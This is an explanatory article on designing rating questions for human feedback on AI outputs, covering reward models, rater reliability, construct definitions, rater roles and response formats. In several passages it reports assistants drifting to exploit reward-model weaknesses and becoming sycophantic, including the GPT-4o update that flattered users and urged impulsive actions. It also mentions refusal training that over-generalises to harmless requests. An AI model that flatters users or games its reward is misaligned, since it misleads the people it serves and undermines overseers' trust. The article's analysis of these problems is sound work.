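# Designing rating questions for human feedback on AI outputs

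## What a rating instrument is and where its answers go

A rating instrument is the set of instructions, questions and answer options, along with their layout and order, used to record a person's judgment of an AI output. Developers use rating instruments to collect these judgments, called human feedback, from people called raters. Raters may be paid contractors, experts in a field such as medicine or tax law, or ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button in a chat window.

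Designing a rating instrument has a lot in common with designing a survey. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, point out that a rater, like someone filling in a web survey, sees a prompt and a set of answer choices, and that both tasks need accurate answers from a suitable range of people. But survey questions vary from one to the next and mostly concern the respondent, while raters judge a series of similar objects, often until they choose to stop. Still, survey researchers have a well-developed theory of how people answer questions, and most of it applies to rating AI outputs.

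### The parts of an instrument

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how to claim a tax refund. The assistant explains the rules correctly but gives the wrong deadline, and it sounds equally certain about both.

A developer who wants to know how good this answer is could show it to a rater, with short instructions to imagine needing the refund and to look up any fact that matters. The rater then responds to an item, which is one question together with its answer options, such as "How accurate is this answer?" with five options from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". The response format is the form the rater's answer takes, in this case a score. The construct is the quality the developer wants the item to measure, in this case factual accuracy. The developer also has to choose the unit, which is how much text one rating covers. If raters score each sentence, the one with the wrong deadline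 gets a low score, but if they score the whole answer, it may still get a 4 out of 5 despite that mistake.

*Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of the field by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, describes human feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns some feedback. For the tax question, the function might return the number 4, the word "no" (to "Could the user safely act on this?"), or a preference for another answer. It might also return the sentence with the deadline in it, which the rater has marked as a serious accuracy error. All of these describe the same text, but an engineer could locate the problem only from the marked sentence.

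Real instruments often mix formats. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an early Anthropic interface in which the rater talks with the model, chooses between two candidate replies, and can add notes and an overall rating of the conversation. Lambert calls designing such interfaces more an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes to them affect the people using them.

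### Three uses for the answers

Developers put ratings to three main uses. They train models on them, they compare models with them, and they look through them for faults.

For training, ratings usually go into a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people would rate new outputs. To compare finished models, a developer can count wins without a reward model. Arena, a public website, shows visitors answers from two models and lets them pick the better one or declare a tie. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from its Mythos 5 model to those from its Opus-class models about 80% of the time, without knowing which model had written which. The fullest example of ratings used to find faults comes from machine translation, where professional translators mark each error in a text and record its type and severity, as Fernandes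 and colleagues describe.

An instrument that serves one use may serve another badly. If raters are too generous to every model by the same amount, a comparison between models is unaffected. For finding faults, one rater who notices the wrong deadline in an answer is more useful than fifty who give the answer a 4. Of the three uses, training is the one where flaws in the instrument matter most, because of how it uses the answers.

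### From comparisons to a reward model

According to Lambert, common practice is to train on comparisons and keep scores as supporting data, although the two formats can give different results about which output is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

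To turn choices into numbers, developers assume that every output has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring one output depends only on the gap between the two rewards. The usual equation for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of outputs A and B. If the rewards are equal, the chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 gives 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the chance, so a reward has no meaning by itself, and comparisons can reveal only the differences between rewards.

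In the standard method, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the whole model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the equation. Much of what the raters recorded may be lost in the process. In the early work that Lambert describes, raters answered on an eight-point scale from strong preference for one reply to strong preference for the other, and the developers then reduced each answer to a win or loss.

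The developer then trains the assistant to produce outputs with high predicted reward, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the reward model is only an estimate, the assistant can drift towards outputs that exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the assistant moves further from its starting point. The penalty slows the drift, but it doesn't show which of the raters' answers were wrong.

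That matters because random and systematic errors have very different effects here. Suppose one answer to the tax question, A, gives the wrong deadline and sounds certain, while another, B, gives the right deadline and advises the user to confirm it with the tax office. Suppose also that raters who look up the date choose B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1 in B's favour. If one choice in five is instead made at random, B's share falls to about 68% and the gap shrinks to about 0.78. The reward model has a weaker signal, but it still ranks B above A.

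Suppose instead that most raters never look up the date and judge by tone, and 73% of them choose A. The reward model fits a gap of 1 in favour of A, and training moves the assistant towards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would only estimate the wrong gap more precisely. Even if both candidates give the wrong deadline, one still wins the comparison, and it may be the one that sounds more confident.

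Raters' habits end up in models this way. Lambert lists several, including a preference for long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that flatter users or agree with what they already believe. Flattery is harder to detect and correct during training than length or formatting, partly because the people who write the instructions seldom think to mention it.

### Human ratings in 2026

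Human ratings are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives to RLHF. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the output against a known answer, which works best in mathematics and coding. With rubrics, the developer divides quality into explicit criteria, an AI judge assesses each one, and the results are combined into a single reward. Rubrics can also be used for open-ended tasks, but they depend heavily on how good the judge is.

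The tax answer shows roughly when to use a program, an AI judge or human raters. A program could compare the deadline in the answer with the official date. An AI judge could probably decide whether the answer meets a rubric item such as "tells the user which form to file". A developer still has reason to ask people whether a nervous first-time filer would understand the explanation, because that question has no answer key.

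Developers still ask people to rate AI outputs. In the July 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data platforms to select preferred responses, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material it used in the later stages of training Gemini. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a service that lets customers tune models on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses when preferences are hard to capture with specific labels. The training data for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 includes material from users and human trainers, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much of it consists of ratings.

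Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that many teams new to the method skip human data altogether. One reason is cost. He says a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000.

### How a rater arrives at an answer

Each answer to a rating question starts with a person reading something and deciding what to click. In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) divided answering a survey question into four steps. The steps became standard in survey research, and Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski developed them further in a 2000 book. According to Effortmark's *Book review*, the book's names for the steps are comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response.

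Comprehension means working out what the question is about. A rater has to understand both the item and the output, and can misread either. One rater may take "accurate" to mean that every statement is true, another that nothing important is missing. People tend to guess the meaning of an unfamiliar term from its context. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked respondents about an obscure American bill, the Monetary Control Bill. When questions about inflation came just before, 27.5% favoured the bill, against 12.5% when the preceding questions were neutral. Respondents had apparently assumed that the bill was meant to reduce inflation. In a replication with a different unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the wording made clear what the issue was.

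Retrieval in a survey means searching memory, but a rater also searches the output, the instructions and perhaps the web. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe retrieval as a kind of sampling that favours whatever comes most easily. The tax answer therefore misleads raters, because its confident tone is easy to notice while the correct deadline takes effort to look up.

Judgment is the step in which a rater combines the information they retrieved. A rater who did look up the date might privately give the rules 5, the clarity 5 and the deadline 1, then average these to get 3.7. Another rater with the same facts may reason that a refund claim filed too late is worthless and give the answer a 1. Both have done the job properly unless the instructions specify how to weigh a single fatal error.

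In the response step, the rater fits the judgment to the available options. A rater who thinks "excellent apart from one disastrous line" has to express that as a single point on a five-point scale. People also edit their answers at this point, to stay consistent with earlier ones or to make a better impression. The steps can also happen out of order. Eckman and colleagues note that reading the answer options can lead a person to reinterpret the question.

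All of this takes effort, and people reduce it by satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to move on instead of working out the best one. Krosnick's *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) applied the idea to surveys and distinguished a milder form, in which retrieval or judgment is incomplete or biased, from a complete form, in which the respondent skips both. A rater who checks the first tax rule, finds it correct and assumes the rest is fine is satisficing mildly, while one who has stopped reading and clicks 4 on everything is satisficing completely. The mild form is probably more dangerous for training because it produces plausible answers that consistently favour whatever looks good at a glance.

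The evidence for these mechanisms comes mostly from surveys. Eckman and colleagues present the mechanisms' effects on AI data largely as hypotheses, and say that researchers have tested only some of them.

### Reliability and validity

The quality of ratings depends on two separate properties, reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same output agree, and validity is how well the ratings measure the construct the designer had in mind.

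The simplest measure of reliability is the share of outputs on which two raters agree, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out. Suppose that two raters each accept or reject 100 outputs. Both accept 60, both reject 20, and they split on the other 20, so they agree on 80. Each rater accepts 70 outputs in total. If they had been accepting 70% at random, they would both accept with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both reject with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes a chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

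kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If both raters accept 90% of outputs, they would agree on 82% by chance, so raters who actually agree on 82% have a kappa of 0, even though their raw agreement is higher than in the first case. Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters, to data with missing ratings, and to scales on which a disagreement between 4 and 5 should count less than one between 1 and 5.

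Neither statistic can detect a mistake that everyone makes. If every rater misses the wrong deadline, they agree perfectly that the tax answer is accurate. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a way to see why. They write each recorded label as a true value plus three kinds of error:

label = true value + error from the output + error from the rater + error from the occasion

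Some rating errors come from the output, when the text itself is hard to judge. A false date, for example, looks like any other date. Others come from a stable trait of the rater, such as knowing nothing about tax, or from the occasion, when the rater is temporarily tired or distracted. Rater and occasion errors make people disagree, so they lower kappa. Averaging over more raters reduces these errors, though the number of raters needed depends on the task. Errors from the output push all raters in the same direction, so they don't reduce agreement and can't be averaged out by adding raters.

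To catch it, the developer needs something outside the ratings, such as the official deadline. Some items have no such outside check. Two careful raters may disagree about whether an explanation has a friendly tone because they want different things from an assistant. Chew and colleagues extend their model to cover this case by letting the true value vary from rater to rater. A designer who treats this kind of disagreement as noise loses information about what people want.

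## Deciding what the ratings should measure and whose judgment counts

When raters disagree about what a word means, the data looks just as it would if they had different tastes. "Helpful" often causes this problem. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. "Helpful" refers to several constructs until the designer picks one of these meanings or says how to combine them.

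### One word, several constructs

Psychologists who build tests want each question to work the same way for everyone who answers it, a property called measurement invariance. Without it, an average over raters mixes answers to what are effectively different questions.

Suppose a first-time filer writes that she is panicking about her tax refund. Answer E patiently explains the rules but names no next step. Answer R calms her down and suggests phoning the tax office. Answer S is a bare list of steps. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative might rank them E, S, R. One who takes it to mean supportive might rank them R, E, S, and one who takes it to mean actionable might rank them S, R, E. In pairwise comparisons, E beats S, S beats R, and R beats E, each by two votes to one. Each answer wins half its votes, so a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry equation would give all three the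 same reward, even though no rater thinks they are equally good.

Asking the same people again wouldn't expose the problem. Each of these raters would probably give the same ranking next week, because each has a real and stable preference about something. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tools, such as differential item functioning analysis, which looks for groups of raters who answer an item differently even though they match on the underlying quality. A designer can also simply ask raters what they took the word to mean. (Some raters have no stable view at all, which is a separate problem that repeated questions can reveal.)

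When raters disagree, the remedy depends on the cause. If they share a definition but want different things, the developer might let users personalise the assistant. If they interpreted a word in the question differently, the designer should fix the question, because personalising would build the misunderstanding into the product.

### Drawing the boundaries

Published definitions of helpfulness don't settle the matter, because they differ too. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) defines a helpful output as one that meets the user's underlying intent, gives actionable information and keeps to a suitable scope. That would favour answer S. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI judge in which a helpful response may show empathy if the user is in a difficult personal situation, but should be concise if the matter is practical.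 Both conditions apply to the panicking filer.

OpenAI took another approach for InstructGPT, an early family of models that it trained with human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the rating instructions. OpenAI told raters that a helpful output follows the user's intention and helps the user solve their task. Its examples included answering the question the user meant to ask, and not assuming that "football" means the American game. Accuracy came under a separate heading, "truthful".

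The course slides *Supervision Engineering* (2025) use the term "supervision contract" for a written statement of what counts as a good answer, which trade-offs apply and what is out of scope. For the tax assistant, the part about helpfulness might read: "An answer is helpful if a first-time filer could take the next step in her claim without searching elsewhere. Reassurance counts only if it corrects a mistaken worry about the claim. Ignore factual errors here, because another item covers them."

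The last sentence of that definition is easy to forget, but without it some raters would mark a wrong deadline down twice and others once. The InstructGPT headings overlap because a wrong tax deadline is both false information, which falls under "truthful", and bad real-world advice, which falls under "harmless".

### A priority rule, and how OpenAI changed one

Even clearly defined constructs can conflict, so raters need to know which one to prioritize. In the InstructGPT project, raters who labelled the training data put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations OpenAI told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

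Under the evaluation rule, raters were normally to favour the more truthful and harmless output. They could prefer a more helpful output only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and didn't concern a high-stakes domain such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. If two outputs were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, raters were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, or mark a tie if the task didn't make clear which one that was. In borderline cases, they could ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

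In the previous section's example, one answer is confident but gives the wrong deadline, and the other is cautious but gives the right one. Under the training rule, a rater who finds the confident answer clearer could choose it even knowing that the date is wrong. Under the evaluation rule, the cautious answer wins because a wrong deadline is more than a slight error and tax is close to legal advice. The same opinion of the two answers can therefore produce different labels. A reward model trained on labels from the training rule would tend to mispredict labels from the evaluation rule wherever helpfulness and truth conflict, so a designer who changes the rule should record which version each label came from.

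OpenAI was slow to put safety first in training because Ouyang and colleagues were still exploring how to do it, particularly by having the model refuse some requests. They worried that a model might over-generalise and refuse harmless requests, and that the right threshold for refusing would vary between applications.

All nineteen raters who answered a voluntary survey about the work agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that they interpreted the instructions the same way. The three raters who judged the panicking filer's answers would probably also have said that "helpful" was clear, even though they interpreted it differently.

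### How much the raters still decide

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (*AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025) called the freedom to decide which output is better "alignment discretion" and tried to measure it. They used two public datasets of human comparisons (the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and PKU-SafeRLHF) and 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of responses, they had GPT-4o judge which response followed each principle better, or whether neither did.

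Buyl and colleagues sorted the pairs by which response each principle favoured. In a consensus, at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. In a conflict, principles favour different responses. For example, "take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "see a doctor" does better at referring people to experts. In a case of indifference, no principle favours either response.

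Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. The researchers counted which principle the human choice agreed with in each conflict, then estimated the raters' priorities using an equation of the same form as Bradley-Terry, with principles in place of outputs. No principle won every time, but raters in HH-RLHF sided most with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and gave low priority to being helpful or obedient, which fits data collected to reduce harm.

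More surprisingly, human labels went against the consensus in 28.9% of consensus pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF's overall preferences, even though the principles leave nothing to decide in these cases. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes them as misreading or ignoring the principles.

Both descriptions are probably too harsh on the raters. The 21 principles came from a separate project, and neither dataset came with a full list of the principles that had guided it, so the raters weren't working from those 21. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. Its own choices broke the consensus less than 1% of the time, but largely because it had defined the consensus. The 28.9% therefore mixes careless ratings with GPT-4o's errors and with considerations missing from the list. Whatever its causes, the disagreement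 carried over into training, and reward models that the researchers trained on the same data broke the consensus about 22% of the time on HH-RLHF and 13% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Writing more principles won't remove this discretion. Buyl and colleagues note that a longer list covers more pairs but probably creates more conflicts between principles, while narrower principles reduce conflicts but may cover fewer pairs.

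If the designer doesn't decide which qualities take priority, the labels will still favor some over others. *Helpful or Safe?* reports a test on 500 random response pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-made labels. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained on safety data agreed on only 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The likely explanation is that the labels often favored responses that were more helpful but less safe. However, the test used only one safety scorer, so some of the gap could come from that scorer's quirks.

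### Three roles for a rater

Whether raters' discretion is a fault depends on why the developer is asking them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters.

Under the extension model, raters stand in for the designers and judge as the designers would if they had time. A designer who thinks a rating is wrong can overrule it. Under the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't, either a fact or what some community thinks, and designers would be irrational to ignore it. Under the authority model, raters settle questions because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. To have this authority, the group has to be random or representative, not just hired, and the developer probably has to consent to it.

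Each role calls for a different instrument. The wordings below adapt Coyne's advice to the tax assistant.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to word the item | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which answer fits our style guide better?" | As error; compare with the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this deadline right?" | As a sign that someone is wrong; measure agreement |
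| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of that community | "Would most taxpayers find this remark rude?" | As part of the finding; keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the assistant be allowed to give this answer?" | As legitimate; settle it by a fair procedure, such as majority vote |

A low kappa is therefore bad news for an item about deadlines but may be perfectly acceptable for one about rudeness.

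Coyne argues that developers often mix the roles in ways that defeat their purpose. If raters are supposed to have authority, removing those who disagree with the designers destroys the independence that gives raters that authority. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People respect a jury, for example, both because it tends to find the truth and because its members were chosen at random.

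InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own labels. But Coyne finds the instructions unclear about whether raters should apply company policy, their own views or the community's. He suggests that gaps like this may partly explain the low agreement common in such data, though he doesn't test this.

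Coyne also criticises OpenAI for testing how well applicants could flag sensitive speech, as if it wanted independent evidence. This is only partly fair, because Ouyang and colleagues scored the test by agreement with the researchers, which is what extension requires. The criticism better fits another part of the screening, in which applicants said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

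Coyne cites Anthropic's researchers as an example of the evidence model. In 2022, they mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. But averaging raters' judgments improves on individual judgments only when all the raters are estimating the same thing.

Coyne mainly recommends dividing ratings into separate dimensions and using the role that suits each. Designers may decide matters of style, since it is their product. People with relevant knowledge should judge a medication dose, and the community should be the source on what is offensive. He would let a representative group decide whether an assistant should take a stance on a politically disputed question. In the tax case, this might mean asking tax advisers about the deadline and asking first-time filers whether they could follow the explanation.

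This is good advice for anyone choosing raters, and a designer can follow it without adopting all of Coyne's philosophy. (How many separate questions one person should answer is a later choice.) Recombining the dimensions is harder. Coyne admits this but says that a single overall rating already contains a hidden weighting, and that designers, experts or the public could choose the weights. He's right that the problem is general, but someone still has to decide which of these groups chooses. Fixed weights would also work badly when an answer has a single fatal error, such as the wrong deadline. A conditional rule like the one in the InstructGPT evaluations works better in that case.

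There is also little evidence for the recommendation. Coyne points to earlier experiments in which ratings of separate aspects outperformed overall ratings, but those experiments did not test whether each aspect should go to a different kind of rater. He calls for experiments on how instructions affect the way raters approach the task.

Using the authority model would be expensive because typical rater pools are far from representative of the public. Among the InstructGPT raters who answered a demographic survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. Such a pool can apply OpenAI's judgment if its members learn the policy well, but their ratings can't be taken as the views of ChatGPT's users.

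### The standards of surveys and of content moderation

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, treat RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation, focusing on how developers select and instruct raters. They find that it falls short of survey standards in construct validity, in defining the population whose views the ratings represent, and in how developers combine and interpret the answers. They also criticize it as content moderation, in which a company decides what to permit or suppress, because developers embed value judgments so deeply in the system that outsiders can hardly examine them.

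Survey research and content moderation have conflicting standards for instructing raters. A survey researcher would object that telling respondents truthfulness outranks helpfulness supplies the answer. A moderation manager would consider the same instruction a policy and would worry if raters didn't follow it. Either practice is defensible, but a developer who gives raters such an instruction can't then present the results as people's own preferences.

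D'Alonzo and colleagues rely on OpenAI's public reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017, so their argument is strongest on disclosure. They judge that OpenAI discloses too little for outsiders to assess whose values a deployed system reflects. OpenAI's unpublished practice could be better or worse than the documents suggest.

### Approval in the moment: the GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up button doesn't specify what quality it is meant to measure, so a user might press it because an answer was correct, kind, or just quick. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, partly because of how the company had used and interpreted this kind of approval.

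OpenAI finished releasing a model update on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

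Suppose a user asks whether she can deduct an expense that the tax rules plainly exclude, and the assistant replies, "Yes, good thinking!" She may give the answer a thumbs-up. When the tax office writes to her about the deduction a year later, she is unlikely to go back and change her rating. Her thumbs-up accurately recorded her approval at the time, but the developer needed to know whether the answer helped her.

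OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what the ratings should measure, but it can still differ from benefit, because someone may be happy for years with an assistant that never contradicts them.

OpenAI didn't establish that thumbs-up data made the model sycophantic. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither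 account reports a comparison between otherwise identical models trained with and without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that data contributed.

OpenAI's explanation of why it released the update was better supported. The update's results on standard tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users had also tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The trial therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped train the model, so it was poorly suited to showing that approval was the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

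In Coyne's terms, the testers, who knew OpenAI's written standards for model behaviour well, extended the designers' judgment, while the users supplied evidence about what they liked. OpenAI apparently had no firm rule for when the two disagreed. Afterwards it committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when the results from users look good.

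## Choosing between scores, comparisons and other response formats

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are about the simplest response format, since the rater judges one output and has two possible answers. Other formats let a rater say how good an output is, or which of several is best. The same opinion can produce quite different data depending on the format.

### Yes or no

In a yes-or-no item, the rater checks an output against one condition, such as "Could the user safely act on this?" A developer can use the answers to train a reward model as a classifier that predicts the chance of a yes. Lambert also mentions Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that trains the assistant on single outputs marked good or bad, so developers don't have to collect pairs.

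A yes/no question works best when the condition has only two states. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof, which is either correct or incorrect. "Is this answer helpful?" has no natural cutoff, so each rater sets their own. A strict rater may say no because of one unclear sentence, while a lenient one says yes to any answer that names the right tax form. The question also stops being informative once most outputs pass, because it can't separate a good answer from an excellent one.

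### Numbered scales and drift between raters

On a numbered scale, the rater gives each output a score, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The matching reward model is a regression model that learns to predict this score. Its predictions are on the same scale, so a developer can use them to discard every answer below a fixed score.

Scores tend to cluster. When Bansal and colleagues had people score answers from 1 to 7, about 80% of the answers scored above 4, and many got a 7. Two answers that both get a 7 look equally good, even if every rater would prefer the same one.

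Raters also use the scale differently, a problem known as scale drift. Suppose a harsh rater would give tax answer A a 3 and answer B a 2, while a lenient rater would give them a 5 and a 4. Both prefer A, but if the harsh rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, B wins by 4 to 3. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) describes a more extreme case on a scale from 0 to 100, where one rater stays between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100.

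A common fix is to convert each rater's scores to z-scores by subtracting the rater's own average and dividing by their own spread. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that this doesn't necessarily work, because scores may not follow a normal distribution and a rater may see some steps on the scale as bigger than others. It also unfairly lowers the scores from a rater who happened to get a batch of good outputs. A safer approach is to have the same raters score every candidate, so that a harsh rater is harsh to all of them, though raters who spread their scores widely will still have more influence on the average.

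### Scale points, labels and averages

The usual advice in survey design is to use five to seven points and describe each one in words. With too few points, raters can't record differences they notice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an Nvidia dataset, when two answers had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. But extra points help only if raters can tell them apart. An odd number of points also provides a midpoint, which raters may choose because an answer is average, because it is good and bad in equal measure, or because they don't want to think about it.

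Labels reduce drift by describing what each number means. Bansal and colleagues labeled only the ends of their scale. A 7 meant the rater couldn't think of any improvement, while a 1 meant the output was terrible and completely useless, could cause real damage, or both. The label for 1 covers two constructs, since an empty reply is useless but a wrong tax deadline does damage. For the tax assistant, a designer might describe 2 as "the user would have to start again elsewhere" and 4 as "the user could act on this, with small gaps".

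Even with good labels, only the order of the points is certain. Raters may not see the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but averaging their scores assumes that they do. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a review of 38 papers that used such scales. In 31 of them, the researchers treated the steps as equal, and they justified this in only one.

Equal steps don't fully solve the problem either, because rounding can reverse a result. Suppose a rater's private opinions run from 0 to 5 and she always rounds up. She thinks model X's two answers deserve 2.0 and 4.0, so rounding leaves their average at 3.0. She thinks model Y's answers deserve 1.1 and 4.1, an average of 2.6, but she scores them 2 and 5. That raises Y's average to 3.5, so Y wrongly beats X. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that such a reversal can happen only when the true averages are less than one point apart, but a gap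 that small is likely when a developer compares a model with its slightly improved successor.

The median, or middle score, does not require equal steps between scores, but it ignores how far the other scores lie from the middle. *Beyond correlation* (2024) notes that researchers still disagree about whether to use the mean or the median.

### Sliders

A slider lets the rater choose any position on a line, typically from 0 to 100. A regression reward model can use the result directly. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend sliders over numbered scales to avoid coarse rounding. Sliders don't reduce drift, so they also recommend showing every rater one example of the best possible output and one of the worst, which gives everyone's scale the same ends.

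Showing raters a correct answer to score against is practical in machine translation, where a professional can supply one, but a story or a piece of advice has no single best version to show. WMT, the main annual machine translation competition, tried a 0–100 scale in 2016, found that it ranked systems much as comparisons did, and has used it since 2017. Scores on such a scale can look more exact than they are, since few raters could explain why an answer deserves 71 rather than 74.

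For open-ended tasks, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose a different question on the same 0–100 scale. The rater reads several outputs from two systems, then estimates the percentage chance that one system is the better writer. They tested this question with 90 raters, who each read stories written from the same five prompts by four sizes of GPT-3 and a human. They expected larger models to beat smaller ones, and humans to beat the smallest model and tie with the largest. The percentage question reproduced all five expected results, while scores from 1 to 5 reproduced two.

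The test is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes the expected order is correct. In addition, one of the five successes was a failure to find a difference, and another was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Still, the question is a sensible way to compare finished systems. Its answers can't be used to train a reward model, because they provide no data about individual outputs.

### Choosing between two outputs

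In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two outputs and picks one. Developers usually fit a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry equation described in the first section. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that ordinary classifiers trained on comparisons generally made better reward models than Bradley-Terry did. The experiment used preferences simulated with an existing reward model, so it is weak evidence of how either method would perform on real raters' choices.

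The main strength of comparisons is that a rater's general harshness cancels out. Raters also don't have to decide what a score of 4 means. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a 2007 machine translation study in which people took longer to score outputs than to rank them, and agreed less when scoring.

A serious weakness of comparisons is that they can't show that both outputs are bad. The Bradley-Terry equation uses only the gap between two rewards, so a choice between two terrible answers produces the same kind of data as a choice between two excellent ones. In a study by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, the best Bradley-Terry reward model gave rewards from −33.5 to about 2.7 on a standard set of test answers. No point in that range means "acceptable", so a developer can use the rewards to choose the best of ten answers but not to reject all ten. The study's regression model instead predicts scores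 between 0 and 4, where 0 means not helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful.

Win rates have a related problem because they don't measure how much better one answer is than another. If model X gives slightly better answers than model Y on 90 questions and dangerous ones on the other 10, X wins 90% of the comparisons, but many people would still choose Y.

The order of the two answers may also affect which one raters prefer. In the Nvidia data, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. This could be because people favour what they read last, or because stronger models appeared second more often. Randomising the order makes it possible to tell these explanations apart.

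### Adding the strength of a preference

A designer can recover some of the lost information by asking how much better the winner is. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave raters six options, from "Response 1 is much better" through two "slightly better" options in the middle to "Response 2 is much better". They then compared three ways of training a Bradley-Terry reward model on the answers:

- The plain version ignores strength.
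- The margin version demands a larger reward gap for a stronger preference.
- The scaled version multiplies the training penalty by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" pair counts as if it appeared three times.

On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the plain and margin versions both scored 91.5% and the scaled version scored 92.7%. Preference strength therefore improved the score only in the scaled version. The raters' written reasons for their choices were less useful for training. Models trained to write out a reason before choosing scored 88.1%, against 90.0% for the same type of model trained only to name the winner.

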